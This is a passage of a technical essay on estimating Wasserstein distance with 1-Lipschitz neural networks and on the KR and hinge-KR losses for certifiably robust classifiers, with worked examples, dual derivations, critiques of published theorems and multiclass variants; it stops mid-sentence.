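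Any finite limit K on the slope fixes this. Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017), in *Wasserstein GAN*, note that the maximum over K-Lipschitz functions is K times W₁. The best K-Lipschitz functions are the potentials multiplied by K, so their decisions are the same. K therefore does not control the trade-off between accuracy and robustness, unlike the scale in cross-entropy or the margin in the hinge loss. Reducing K lowers the value of the objective but not the Wasserstein distance, which depends only on the two distributions, although *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) suggests that it can reduce the distance.

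### How networks came to estimate the distance

Neural networks were first applied to this problem in image generation. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator, which produces images, against a second network that compares them with real ones. Arjovsky and colleagues wanted a measure of the gap between generated and real images that shrinks smoothly as the generator improves. They give the example of a uniform distribution on a vertical line segment and a copy of it shifted sideways by θ. The W₁ distance between the two is |θ|, which falls steadily as the copy approaches the original. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, which the original GAN implicitly minimises, has the same value for every nonzero θ, so its gradient is zero and cannot guide the generator. In their Wasserstein GAN, the second network, called the "critic", is trained to maximise the difference of means in the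 duality theorem.

*Wasserstein GAN* (2017) limits the critic's slope by clipping every weight to a small interval, such as −0.01 to 0.01, after each update. This bounds the Lipschitz constant, but by an unknown number. The paper calls clipping "a clearly terrible way to enforce a Lipschitz constraint" and keeps it because it was simple and worked fairly well. Gulrajani and colleagues found that clipped critics learned much too simple functions on toy data, and that in a 12-layer critic the gradients grew or decayed exponentially with depth at each of three clipping thresholds. *On the regularization of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) partly explains this for ReLU networks by showing that very few functions that satisfy the clipping rule use the full slope it allows, so clipped networks can almost never represent the potential.

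Gulrajani and colleagues replaced clipping with a gradient penalty, which adds

λ × mean of (‖gradient of f‖ − 1)²

to the loss, with λ = 10. They evaluate it at random points on lines between real and generated images. The penalty comes from the unit-gradient property, but that property concerns matched pairs, and the lines join pairs drawn independently. *Gradient penalty from a maximum margin perspective* (2019) gives this as a reason why the method need not estimate W₁. In the four-point example, the penalty would charge a potential that is level between 3 and 4, although that potential is optimal. The penalty is also only a soft constraint, so the trained critic can exceed slope 1 and its scores certify nothing.

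Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by an estimate of its largest singular value, which bounds the slope of the whole network. The other singular values may be well below 1, however, so the gradient can still shrink. Anil and colleagues avoided this with Björck orthonormalisation, an iterative procedure that moves a matrix to the nearest one with all singular values equal to 1. The synthetic problem described in the background section was built so that W₁ is exactly 1. On that problem with 512 input dimensions, going from three layers to seven raised the ReLU score only from 0.46 to 0.49, and the pair-sorting score from 0.72 to 0.88.

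They then estimated the distance between real images and the output of a trained GAN, using three-layer networks.

| Activation | MNIST, spectral normalisation | MNIST, orthonormal | CIFAR-10, spectral normalisation | CIFAR-10, orthonormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.95 | 1.40 | 1.12 | 1.39 |
| Sorting in pairs | 1.36 | 2.16 | 1.62 | 2.08 |
| Sorting in groups of nine | 1.70 | 2.31 | 1.41 | 2.23 |

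A 1-Lipschitz network can only underestimate W₁, so larger estimates are better. Changing both the activation and the weights multiplied the estimate by 2.4 on MNIST and 2.0 on CIFAR-10. The true distances are unknown, so the table ranks the networks but doesn't show how far the best estimates are below W₁.

### What tests of the estimates found

Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021), in *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*, compared the estimates of gradient-penalty critics with exact Wasserstein distances. For two fixed sets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, they solved the linear programme and got a distance of 41.21. They then trained critics on the same sets for 300,000 updates, far more than a critic gets during GAN training. Since the penalty does not hold the slope at 1, they divided each estimate by the steepest gradient they could find. That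 gradient may be below the true Lipschitz constant, which would make the corrected estimate larger than it should be. The estimates were still about ten times too small. In a two-dimensional test with a mixture of eight Gaussians, the true distance at the end of training was 6.92 times the estimate.

Even the exact distance between two finite samples can be a misleading estimate of the distance between the underlying distributions. Its expected error shrinks like n^(−1/d) for n samples in d dimensions. At d = 20, a rough estimate of the effective dimension of CIFAR-10, halving the error takes about a million times as many samples. Stanczuk and colleagues drew pairs of samples from one 20-dimensional Gaussian, where the true distance is 0, and extrapolated that an error of 0.1 would need more than 10²⁰ samples. Both of their image sets came from CIFAR-10, so a good part of the 41.21 probably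 reflects sparse sampling. A critic that matched that figure would have fitted features specific to those 20,000 images.

Korotin and colleagues built pairs of high-dimensional distributions for which W₁ is known. They chose a 1-Lipschitz function u, the minimum of several cones, and formed Q by moving each point of a distribution P downhill along a line on which u has slope 1. Every point and its destination satisfy the matched-pair equation, so u is a potential and W₁ is the average distance moved. On such pairs, including distributions of CIFAR-10-sized images and of 64 × 64 faces, none of the popular estimation methods computed W₁ accurately, though many recovered a useful approximation of the potential's gradient. Results are better in low dimensions. *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks* (2020) reports that GroupSort networks approximated W₁ well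 on 40 pairs of two-dimensional Gaussian mixtures.

A classifier's certificates stay valid however poorly the network estimates W₁, because they depend only on the network being 1-Lipschitz. A poor estimate means that the scores are smaller on average than they could be.

### The KR loss as a measure of certificates

The mean signed certificate is the average of the signed score y f(x) over the data, so the certificates of misclassified inputs count as negative. Béthune and colleagues introduced it under the name Mean Certifiable Robustness, reasoning that a confident error is worse than a hesitant one and should count against the classifier. If the classes are equally common,

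mean signed certificate = ½ (mean of f on P − mean of f on Q) = −½ × KR loss.

A Kantorovich potential therefore has the highest mean signed certificate of any 1-Lipschitz function, W₁/2. Training a 1-Lipschitz classifier with another loss cannot give a higher mean.

An average score can be high for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. The derivative of the KR loss with respect to each score is −1/n for n positive examples and +1/n for n negative examples, whatever the score is. Within each class, the derivative is therefore the same for an input classified correctly by a wide margin as for a misclassified one.

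The loss also leaves the decision threshold undetermined. Adding a constant C to f raises both class means by C, so their difference doesn't change. This means f + C is a potential whenever f is, and a large enough C puts every input in the positive class. This holds for imbalanced classes too, because the loss averages within each class before subtracting. The hinge loss with a very large margin averages over all inputs together, which is why it can push predictions towards the majority class. Serrurier and colleagues fix the threshold for the KR loss by subtracting the midpoint of the two class means from f. This is a convention, and the loss doesn't guarantee that it gives the most accurate threshold.

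### Six points on a line

Suppose the positives are at 0, 4 and 8 and the negatives at 3, 7 and 11, each with mass 1/3 in its class. The optimal plan moves each positive 3 to the right, so W₁ is 3. An optimal potential must satisfy f(0) − f(3) = 3, f(4) − f(7) = 3 and f(8) − f(11) = 3, but f(4) − f(3) and f(8) − f(7) can each be anything between −1 and 1. Setting both to 1 is best for accuracy. With f(0) = 0, the positives then score 0, −2 and −4 and the negatives −3, −5 and −7. The mean scores are −2 and −5, which differ by 3.

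The highest negative score, −3, is above the lowest positive score, −4, so no threshold separates the classes. A threshold of −2.5 classifies five of the six points correctly. The table shows the potential, shifted to put this threshold at zero, beside the nearest-neighbour function (d₋ − d₊)/2 from the previous section.

| Position | Class | Potential | Potential + 2.5 | Nearest-neighbour function |
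|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | + | 0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | − | −3 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 4 | + | −2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 7 | − | −5 | −2.5 | −0.5 |
| 8 | + | −4 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| 11 | − | −7 | −4.5 | −1.5 |

The nearest-neighbour function classifies all six points correctly. Its mean signed certificate is 0.83, against 1.5 for the potential, and its KR loss is −1.67, against −3. Switching to the potential lowers the signed certificate by 2 at the point 8, which it misclassifies, and raises it by 1, 2 and 3 at the points 0, 7 and 11. The nearest-neighbour function has higher certified accuracy at radius 0.4 (100% against 83%), while the potential has higher certified accuracy at radius 2 (50% against 0%).

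Centring does worse than the best threshold here. It puts the threshold at the midpoint of the class means, −3.5, which misclassifies 3 and 8 and gets four of six points right. Cross-entropy with a very small scale τ gives the same threshold. With balanced classes, the linear term of its expansion selects the potentials, and the next term, τ² f(x)²/8, selects among them the one with the smallest mean squared score. In this example, that is the potential in the table, centred at −3.5.

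Accuracy in this example approaches 50% as points are added. With n points per class, positives at 0, 4, 8 and so on, and a negative 3 to the right of each positive, W₁ is still 3. Any potential scores each positive 3 higher than its matched negative. For any threshold T, both points of a pair are therefore correct only if the negative's score lies within 3 below T, and otherwise exactly one is. The negative's score drops by at least 2 from one pair to the next, so at most two of these scores fit in that range. At most n + 2 of the 2n points are correct, which is 60% for n = 10 and 51% for n = 100. The KR loss is −3 for every n, and the two classes never share a point.

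Béthune and colleagues use this construction to prove that a potential's error can come arbitrarily close to one half even when the classes are disjoint. Their proof counts n + 1 correct points where the maximum is n + 2, so for 20 points per class they give a maximum accuracy of 52.5% instead of 55%. The correction doesn't change the limit of one half.

The same weakness appears on less contrived data. Serrurier and colleagues trained a network with the KR loss on the two-moons dataset, whose classes are two interlocking crescents of points that a curved boundary separates easily. The centred classifier did better than chance, but the scores of the two classes overlapped and its accuracy was poor. With a hinge term added to the loss, a network in DEEL's *Example 2*, a notebook for a library of 1-Lipschitz layers, reaches about 99.9% training accuracy on the same kind of data.

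## What can be derived about the hinge-KR loss

The hinge loss gives no gradient to inputs past the margin. A classifier that minimizes the KR loss can misclassify nearly half the inputs, even when the two classes do not touch. Serrurier and colleagues add the two losses to get both accuracy and large certificates. The dual of the sum is still a transport problem, so on small examples we can calculate exactly when the combination succeeds.

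### The loss and its two conventions

Write P for the positive class and Q for the negative class. For a 1-Lipschitz function f, the hinge-KR loss is

L(f) = (mean of f on Q) − (mean of f on P) + α × mean of max(0, m − y f(x)),

where the last mean runs over all inputs together. The original paper writes λ for α and fixes m = 1 for two classes. Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2022), in *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, state it for any m.

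Suppose m = 0.5 and α = 10, and that two positive inputs score 0.8 and −0.24 while two negative inputs score −0.3 and −1.0. The class means are 0.28 and −0.65, so the KR loss is −0.93. The four hinge losses are 0, 0.74, 0.2 and 0, with mean 0.235. The total is −0.93 + 10 × 0.235 = 1.42.

Béthune and colleagues define the loss for one example instead:

−y f(x) + α max(0, m − y f(x)).

With balanced classes, averaging −y f(x) over all inputs gives half the KR loss, while the hinge term is unchanged. The per-example form with hinge weight α is therefore half the class-mean form with weight 2α, so α doubles when converting from the per-example form to the class-mean form. In the example above, the per-example form with α = 5 gives −0.465 + 1.175 = 0.71, half of the 1.42 that the class-mean form gives with α = 10. The class-mean form is used below.

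With n inputs in each class and hinge weight α, the derivative of the loss with respect to one input's score has size 1/n past the margin and (1 + α/2)/n short of it. An input past the margin therefore still has a gradient, which it would not have under the hinge loss alone. At α = 50, the value Serrurier and colleagues used in their experiments, an input short of the margin has 26 times the gradient of one past it. Rescaling the inputs changes the right margin m but not the right α, because m is a distance and α is a pure number.

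### The dual problem

The dual follows from rewriting one input's contribution to −L. For a positive input with balanced classes, the contribution is

f(x) − (α/2) max(0, m − f(x)) = m + min over s of s (f(x) − m), with s between 1 and 1 + α/2.

If f(x) is above m, the minimum is f(x), reached at s = 1. If f(x) is below m, the minimum is reached at s = 1 + α/2, which gives the hinge penalty. The same identity holds for a negative input z, with −f(z) in place of f(x) and a separate weight t in place of s.

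Minimising L now means maximising over f the minimum over all these weights. The expression is linear in f for fixed weights and linear in the weights for fixed f, so a minimax theorem lets us swap the two steps and choose f first. For fixed weights, the maximum over f is infinite unless both classes have the same total weight, because adding a constant to f would otherwise raise the value without limit. If the totals agree, Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality says that the maximum is the least cost of transporting the reweighted positives onto the reweighted negatives. Each unit of transported mass also brings in −m from its positive end and −m from its negative end. Therefore

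highest value of −L = 2m + min over π of the sum of π(x, z) (‖x − z‖ − 2m),

where each positive input sends, and each negative input receives, between 1 and 1 + α/2 times its own mass.

Pairs closer than 2m have a negative cost, so the optimal plan sends as much extra mass between them as the limits allow. Pairs further apart have a positive cost, so extra mass there helps only if it reduces the cost elsewhere. Close pairs, which are the hardest to classify, therefore get extra weight.

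Two points are enough to check the formula. Put the positive at a and the negative at −a, a distance of 2a apart. If a ≥ m, extra mass does not help, and the value is (2a − 2m) + 2m = 2a. If a < m, the plan moves the largest permitted mass, and the value is

(2a − 2m)(1 + α/2) + 2m = 2a − α(m − a).

The function f(x) = x gives the same values, a KR loss of −2a and a mean hinge loss of max(0, m − a).

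The weights in the optimal plan match the gradients. An input with a score beyond the margin has weight 1, an input short of the margin has weight 1 + α/2, and an input exactly at the margin can have any weight in between. Because the two classes have equal total weight, equally many positive and negative inputs fall short of the margin, apart from ties at the margin. This condition sets the decision threshold, which the KR loss alone does not determine. When the classes are imbalanced and a share p of the inputs is positive, the maximum weights become 1 + αp for positives and 1 + α(1 − p) for negatives.

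Mathematicians call transport with adjustable masses unbalanced optimal transport. *Scaling Algorithms for Unbalanced Transport Problems* (2016) derives a dual for a broad family of such problems from the Fenchel-Rockafellar theorem, a general result in convex duality that Serrurier and colleagues also use. *A Network Simplex Framework For Discrete Unbalanced Optimal Transport* (2026) assumes smooth, strictly convex penalties for changing the masses. The hinge-KR dual doesn't satisfy that assumption because it has a constant reward per unit of mass and hard limits on the masses.

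### A misprint in the published theorem

Theorem 2 of the 2021 paper states the dual differently. For m = 1, it minimises

(transport cost) + (mass sent) + (mass received) − 1,

with the positives sending between p and p(1 + α) times their mass and the negatives receiving between 1 − p and (1 − p)(1 + α) times theirs. The two mass terms penalise extra mass instead of rewarding it. In the two-point example, extra mass then only adds to the total, so the printed formula gives a for every α. The true value is 2a when a ≥ 1 and 2a − α(1 − a) when a < 1.

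The penalty functions in the paper's proof have the opposite sign, so they reward extra mass. A later equation, in the appendix's proof of Proposition 2, has the sign and scale derived here. If we correct only the sign, Theorem 2 becomes the dual of the per-example form of the loss, which explains the factor of one half. The 2022 paper repeats the sign error and replaces 1 + α with m + α in the mass limits. The margin m belongs in the transport cost, not in these limits. With m = 0.5 and α = 0.2, for example, the upper limit is below the lower one, so no transport plan satisfies both.

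### Why a minimum exists

Serrurier and colleagues prove that for every α > 0 some 1-Lipschitz function attains the lowest hinge-KR loss. Their proof first rules out functions with very large scores. Let ψ be a potential, let H be its mean hinge loss, and let q be the share of the smaller class. Suppose f has a score above

m + (diameter of the input region) + H/q

at some point. Since f is 1-Lipschitz, its score is then above m + H/q everywhere. Every negative input has a hinge loss above 2m + H/q, so the mean hinge loss of f is above H. The KR loss of f cannot be lower than that of ψ, so f has a higher total loss than ψ. Very negative scores fail for the same reason.

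The remaining functions are 1-Lipschitz and have bounded scores. By the Ascoli-Arzelà theorem, any sequence of such functions on a closed, bounded region has a subsequence that converges uniformly to another such function. If the losses along the sequence approach the lowest possible value, the limit attains it. The minimiser need not be unique, and a network of fixed size may not be able to represent one.

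The proof requires a bounded input region, both classes present, and a positive α. It also requires the KR term to average within each class, so that adding a constant to f doesn't change it. In the per-example form, adding a constant does change the KR term when the classes are imbalanced. Suppose 90% of the inputs are positive and f increases by a constant C. The −y f(x) part falls by 0.8C, while the hinge part rises by about 0.1αC once C is large. If α is below 8, the loss falls without limit as C grows, and the classifier predicts the majority class everywhere. The class-mean form has a minimum for any α > 0 on the same data.

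### Slope 1 between matched points

For a minimiser f and a cheapest plan π, the primal and dual values are equal, so every inequality between them is an equality. As with the KR loss alone, this requires

f(x) − f(z) = ‖x − z‖ wherever the plan moves mass.

So f has slope 1 along the whole segment between matched points. Every input has weight at least 1, so every input is at the end of such a segment unless its mass stays in place because the classes overlap. The same derivation for the hinge loss alone gives weights between 0 and 1. Inputs past the margin have weight 0 and are unmatched, so f need not be steep near them.

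Serrurier and colleagues state this result as the existence of a minimiser whose gradient has length 1 almost surely. They assume that the optimal plan is absolutely continuous, meaning that it has a density over pairs (x, z). Taken literally, this is impossible in two or more dimensions. Where f has a gradient, all of a point's partners lie on one ray, which runs opposite to the gradient for a positive point and along it for a negative point, and a ray has no volume. The proof only needs each class to have a density and the plan to move all the mass. The densities matter because a 1-Lipschitz function can have corners, but only on a set of zero volume, and a class with a density gives such a set probability zero.

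A finite training set has no density, so f may have no gradient at the training points. For example, if a point has partners in two different directions, f has a corner there, since its gradient would have to point both ways. Inside the segments joining partners, the gradient exists and has length 1.

The 2022 paper uses this slope to show when certificates are exact. If x is positive and both x and its partner z are correctly classified, then f falls at slope 1 from f(x) to f(z) ≤ 0, so it reaches zero at distance f(x) from x. No boundary point can be closer, so the certificate equals the true distance. The nearest adversarial example is then x − f(x)∇f(x), if the gradient exists. However, f need not be a signed distance function everywhere, because the hinge-KR loss fixes the slope only along the segments between partners. Brau and colleagues note that a smooth score equals the signed distance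 near the boundary if its gradient has length 1 on an open region around the boundary.

### The six points with a hinge term

The six points from the previous section have positives at 0, 4 and 8 and negatives at 3, 7 and 11. The closest opposite pairs are 1 apart, so with m = 0.5 a 1-Lipschitz function can just reach the margin at every point. The optimum of the hinge-KR loss changes at α = 2.

| Position | Class | Score, α below 2 | Score, α above 2 | Nearest-neighbour function |
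|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | + | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | − | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 4 | + | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 7 | − | −2.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 8 | + | −1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 11 | − | −4.5 | −2.5 | −1.5 |

When α is below 2, the minimiser is a KR potential. Only the point at 8 falls short of the margin, by 2, so the mean hinge loss is 1/3 and the total is −3 + α/3. The potential classifies five of the six points correctly, and the mean signed certificate is 1.5. Adding any constant up to 2 to this potential gives the same total, because the hinge loss at 3 rises by as much as the hinge loss at 8 falls. Some of these tied functions classify only four points correctly, so a small hinge term narrows the choice of threshold without always selecting the most accurate one.

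Above 2, every point is classified correctly with a certificate of at least 0.5. The hinge loss is zero, the KR loss is −7/3, and the mean signed certificate is 7/6, or about 1.17. The nearest-neighbour function also has zero hinge loss, but its mean signed certificate is 0.83. The KR term widens the certificates at 0 and 11 from 1.5 to 2.5 without reducing accuracy.

The dual proves that these functions are optimal. Matching each point once moves mass from 0 to 3, 4 to 7 and 8 to 11. Each move has a cost of 3 − 2m = 2, and each carries mass 1/3, so the dual value is 2 + 1 = 3. Another plan covers each point at least once, by moving mass 1/3 along each of these pairs:

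- 0 to 3, at cost 2
- 4 to 3, at cost 0
- 8 to 7, at cost 0
- 8 to 11, at cost 2.

The covering plan has dual value 4/3 + 1 = 7/3. Points 3 and 8 carry twice their own mass in this plan, which the limit 1 + α/2 allows only if α ≥ 2. For smaller α, the best plan is a mixture of the two plans with a share α/2 of the covering plan, and the mixture has value 3 − α/3. In both cases, the value equals −L for the function in the table, so no 1-Lipschitz function has a lower loss than that one.

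The table also illustrates the certificate results. For α above 2, all partners are correctly classified and each certificate is exact. For α below 2, the point at 11 has a certificate of 4.5, but the nearest boundary is 6.5 away, at 4.5 on the line. The only partner of the point at 11 is the misclassified point at 8.

On longer versions of this line, a much smaller α removes most of the errors. With 100 points per class and the KR loss alone, no potential classifies more than 51% of points correctly. With α = 0.3, each point can carry up to 15% extra mass. At the left end, the point at 0 must still send all its mass to 3, but the point at 4 can send 15% of its mass back to 3 and 85% on to 7, and the point at 8 can then send 30% back. The share moving right falls by 15 percentage points at each step and reaches zero after seven steps. After that, each positive sends all its mass to the negative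 1 to its left, until the same pattern appears in reverse at the right end. The matched-pair equation gives six misclassified negatives at the left end and six misclassified positives at the right, so accuracy is 94%. The number of errors is at most 4/α for any length of line. For any fixed α > 0, accuracy therefore approaches 100% as points are added, whereas with the KR loss alone it approaches 50%.

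### Does separation guarantee zero hinge loss?

Serrurier and colleagues claim in Proposition 2 that if the classes are balanced and any two points from opposite classes are more than 2m apart, then every minimiser of the hinge-KR loss has zero hinge loss for every α ≥ 0. They state it for functions with Lipschitz constant 1/ε and a margin of 1, which is the same problem as 1-Lipschitz functions with margin m = ε.

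The six points are a counterexample. Their smallest gap is exactly 1, so m = 0.5 does not meet the strict condition, but m = 0.4 does. The change still happens at α = 2, as it does for every m up to 0.5. At m = 0.4 and α = 1, the minimisers are potentials with a mean hinge loss of 0.3, and each misclassifies at least one point. The case α = 0 is simpler, because the loss is then the KR loss and adding a constant to f does not change it.

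The proof fails where it replaces plans that can carry extra mass with ordinary plans. Although each move has a positive cost, ‖x − z‖ − 2m, extra mass can reduce the total by allowing lower-cost pairings. With m = 0.4, the three one-to-one moves cost 2.2 each, or 6.6 in total. The covering plan moves more mass, but its four moves cost 2.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 2.2, or 4.8 in total.

A corrected version needs a large enough α. Suppose there are n ≥ 2 points in each class and all opposite pairs are at least 2m apart. Without an upper limit on mass, the cheapest plan that covers every point can leave out any move whose two ends both have other partners. What remains is a set of hubs, each with its own partners, and no hub can have more than n − 1. If 1 + α/2 is greater than n − 1, no point reaches the upper limit. A point short of the margin would have to reach it, so there are none. Hence

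α > 2(n − 2) guarantees zero hinge loss.

For the six points this gives α > 2, which is exactly the threshold. With 25,000 images per class it gives α > 50,000, approximately, but that is for the worst case, where nearly all the points of a class share one partner. For the long line above, α > 2 is enough for any n, because no point in its covering plan has more than two partners.

Proposition 2's claim that the minimiser is a potential if ε ≥ 1 is also false. Multiplying all six positions by 3 makes the smallest gap 3, so m = 1 is allowed. For α above 2, the minimiser then has zero hinge loss but is not a potential. Perfect accuracy and the largest possible mean signed certificate are incompatible on these points, so no choice of α gives both.

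The 2022 paper restates the accuracy claim for classes at least ε apart and any m below 2ε. If the closest pair is exactly ε apart, a 1-Lipschitz classifier can reach the margin at both points only when m ≤ ε/2, so the allowed m can be almost four times too large. For example, take two points a distance 1 apart and m = 1.9. For any α, the loss is the same whether the positive point scores 0.5 or −0.9, and a score of −0.9 misclassifies it. The direct argument for exact certificates in the section on slopes avoids this problem because it requires only that the matched points be correctly classified.

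### Small and large hinge weights

Béthune and colleagues describe the hinge weight α as controlling the trade-off between accuracy and robustness, with the KR loss at α = 0 and the hinge loss as α → ∞. The limits are slightly better than using either loss alone, because the smaller term still selects among solutions with equal values of the dominant loss.

As α → 0, the minimisers of the hinge-KR loss approach the Kantorovich potentials with the lowest hinge loss. For a finite training set, the problem is a linear programme, so the minimisers are exactly these potentials for every positive α below some threshold. The threshold is 2 for the six points, and it shrinks on the longer line as points are added.

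Dividing the hinge-KR loss by α gives the hinge loss plus 1/α times the KR loss. As α → ∞, the minimisers are therefore the functions with the lowest hinge loss and, among those, the highest mean signed certificate. For a finite training set, this holds exactly for every α above some finite value. On the six points, both the nearest-neighbour function and the better function in the table minimise the pure hinge loss, but only the better one minimises the hinge-KR loss.

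Breaking ties by the mean certificate can make some individual certificates smaller. Suppose m = 0.8 on the six points, which is more than half the smallest gap. The hinge loss alone is the same wherever the boundary between 3 and 4 falls, as long as neither signed score exceeds 0.8. With α above 2, the hinge-KR loss puts the boundary as close to 3 as it can without increasing the hinge loss, because this also raises the score at 0. The signed scores at 3 and 4 are then 0.2 and 0.8, and the same happens at 8 and 7. At m = 1.2, the scores at 3 and 8 have the wrong sign.

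If m is larger still, α stops mattering altogether. When no signed score exceeds m, the loss for balanced classes is

L(f) = (1 + α/2) × KR loss + αm,

and its minimisers are potentials whatever the value of α. On the six points this happens from m = 3.5, which is the largest score of the centred potential. A large hinge weight therefore can't make up for a margin that is too large.

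## From two classes to many, and how the settings are chosen

A classifier with q classes has q outputs and predicts the class with the highest score, so the sign of a single function no longer gives the decision. Researchers have extended the hinge-KR loss to this case in several ways, which differ in what they compare the true class with. The meanings of m and α depend on this choice.

### One classifier per class

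Serrurier and colleagues train q two-class problems at once. Output f_k separates class k from all the other classes, with the loss

(mean of f_k outside class k) − (mean of f_k on class k) + α × mean of max(0, m − s_k f_k(x)),

where s_k is +1 for inputs of class k and −1 for all others. The last mean runs over all inputs, and the total loss is the sum over the q outputs. They normalise each output separately, so the certified radius is half the gap between the top two scores.

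It helps to collect everything that one input of class t contributes. If the classes are equally common, and we average over the outputs instead of summing, the contribution is

−f_t + (mean of f_j over j ≠ t) + (α/q) × [max(0, m − f_t) + sum over j ≠ t of max(0, m + f_j)].

The KR part widens the gap between the true score and the average wrong score, but the certificate depends on the highest wrong score.

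Because of the factor α/q, the same α also has less effect on the true class's score as the number of classes q grows. With ten classes and α = 50, the gradient on that score is 6 times as large below the margin as above it. With 1,000 classes it is only 1.05 times as large, so the hinge term hardly affects that score unless α grows with q.

### The true class against the runner-up

Béthune and colleagues use the margin directly, in the sense of the true score minus the highest other score. The loss for one input is

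−margin + α max(0, m − margin).

The published formula has "arg max" where it should have "max". If each output is 1-Lipschitz on its own, the average margin is twice the mean signed certificate, so the KR part maximises that mean. With two classes, the formula reduces to the per-example hinge-KR loss on f₁ − f₂.

### Weighting the wrong classes

Comparing with the runner-up alone gives no gradient to the other wrong classes. DEEL, the research programme that maintains the main software for these losses, offers two smoother versions in torchlip, its PyTorch library. DEEL describes the first in words: it uses a softmax, and a higher temperature puts more weight on the highest wrong scores. A formula that fits this description is

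−f_t + Σ w_j f_j + α [max(0, m − f_t) + Σ w_j max(0, m + f_j)],

where the sums run over the wrong classes and w_j = exp(T f_j) / Σ exp(T f_i). At T = 0 the weights are equal, and the KR part is the same as in the one-against-all loss. As T grows, only the runner-up counts. The hinge weight on the true score is α for any number of classes, which avoids the α/q problem.

The second version replaces the highest wrong score in the runner-up form with a log-sum-exp, (1/T) log Σ exp(T f_j), which is smooth and has the same weights w_j as its derivatives. It exceeds the true maximum by up to log(q − 1)/T, which is 6.9 for 1,000 classes at T = 1. If the temperature T is too low, the loss would therefore penalize many correct predictions as if they were wrong.

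### A three-class example

Suppose the scores are 0.5, 0.2 and −0.6, the first class is correct, α = 10, and the target radius is 0.4. The one-against-all and softmax forms need m = 0.4, since meeting the margin on both the correct output and a competing one gives a gap of 0.8. The runner-up and log-sum-exp forms need m = 0.8.

| Loss | Value | Gradient with respect to the three scores |
|---|---|---|
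| One-against-all, averaged over outputs | 1.30 | (−1, 3.83, 0.5) |
| Runner-up | 4.70 | (−11, 11, 0) |
| Softmax weights, T = 1 | 3.59 | (−1, 7.59, 0.31) |
| Log-sum-exp, T = 1 | 8.78 | (−11, 7.59, 3.41) |

The softmax row is computed with the weights held constant. In the one-against-all and softmax forms, the true class's score of 0.5 already exceeds its margin of 0.4, so only the KR term acts on it, and nearly all the gradient is on the second score. The runner-up form has gradients of equal size on both scores because it depends only on their difference. In the log-sum-exp form, the smoothed runner-up score is 0.57 instead of 0.2, so the true score falls 0.07 below it even though the prediction is correct.

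### The disagreement over one-against-all

Serrurier and colleagues say that the optimal transport interpretation still holds for the one-against-all loss, and it does for each output separately. Each term of the sum involves only one output, so minimising over 1-Lipschitz functions solves a separate transport problem between each class and the rest, and the results on existence and slope still apply. In a real network, though, the outputs share every layer but the last, so they cannot be optimised independently. The interpretation also does not cover the gap between two outputs, which determines the certificate.

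Béthune and colleagues object that the zero level of f_k is no longer a decision boundary, and conclude that the approach "fails to yield meaningful certificates". They are right about the zero level, and as a result the one-against-all hinge can penalise an input that is already certified at the target radius. For example, suppose the scores are −0.1, −0.5 and −0.9, the first class is correct and the target radius is 0.2. The gap of 0.4 is enough to certify the input, and the runner-up hinge (m = 0.4) is zero. The one-against-all hinge (m = 0.2) still penalises the true score for being 0.3 too low. Adding 0.3 to all three scores would remove the penalty without changing the decision or the certificate.

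The conclusion goes too far, however. Half the gap between the top two scores is a valid certificate whatever the loss, and an input with zero one-against-all hinge loss has a certified radius of at least m. The one-against-all hinge isn't harder to satisfy on the training set either. Suppose inputs from different classes are always at least 2m apart, and set

f_k(x) = ½ (distance to the nearest input outside class k − distance to the nearest input of class k).

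Each f_k is 1-Lipschitz, at least m on class k and at most −m on the other classes, so every hinge term is zero. If two inputs from different classes are closer than 2m, neither form of the hinge term can reach zero for a target radius of m. The two forms can therefore reach zero on exactly the same data.

Béthune and colleagues report that the runner-up form beat one-against-all in both robust accuracy and training time, but only in one sentence, without figures. I would put more weight on the difference in the KR part, where the runner-up form maximises the average certificate and one-against-all maximises a gap to the average wrong class.

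### Class imbalance and batches

The KR term averages within each class because transport duality compares two distributions of mass 1. If it averaged over all inputs together, shifting every score towards the majority class would improve it. The one-against-all loss has this imbalance even on balanced data. With ten classes, each output has nine negative inputs for every positive one, and at that 90:10 split the pooled two-class loss has no minimum when α is below 8. With q classes the threshold is q − 2, or 98 for 100 classes.

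The runner-up form does pool all inputs, but it is safe unless one class holds more than half of them. Raising the score of class k by a large constant C lowers the KR part by C on inputs of class k and raises it by about C on the others. If class k makes up a share p > 1/2 of the inputs, α must exceed (2p − 1)/(1 − p), which is again 8 for p = 0.9.

Training computes the class means separately for each batch. Suppose a batch has one positive input with score 0.8 and three negative inputs with scores −0.3, −1.0 and 0.1. The KR loss is −0.4 − 0.8 = −1.2. The positive score has gradient −1 and each negative score has gradient +1/3, so the rarer class has more influence per input. The hinge term adds a gradient of magnitude α divided by the batch size for every input short of the margin.

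If a batch contains no input of a class, that class's mean is zero divided by zero. In a random batch of 256 from balanced data, the probability that a given class is missing is 0.9²⁵⁶, or about 2 in a trillion, with ten classes, 7.6% with 100 classes, and 77% with 1,000.

Treating the missing mean as zero avoids the error but biases the loss. On those batches the KR term only pushes the output down, and nothing compensates on the others. With 100 classes, shifting f_k down by C lowers the expected KR term by 0.076C, and α must exceed 7.6 for the hinge term to stop the drift. With 1,000 classes it must exceed 774. There are three ways to avoid the bias:

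- Skip the KR term of a class on batches where the class is missing.
- Divide by the expected number of inputs per class instead of the number in the batch.
- Sample the batch by class. DEEL's *Demo 2*, a two-moons notebook, draws exactly half of each batch from each class.

Splitting a batch across several processors causes a related problem. If one processor holds one positive input with score 0.8 and another holds three with score 0.2 each, the average of the two means is 0.5, but the mean over all four positive inputs is 0.35. This is probably why DEEL requires a special flag and preprocessed labels for multi-processor training with the KR losses.

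### What alpha means in each library

DEEL's two libraries use α differently. In deel-lip, the TensorFlow library, the loss is the KR loss plus α times the hinge loss, as in the class-mean form, and α has no stated upper limit. In torchlip, α lies between 0 and 1, where 0 gives the KR loss and 1 gives the hinge loss. The natural formula is

(1 − α) × KR loss + α × hinge loss,

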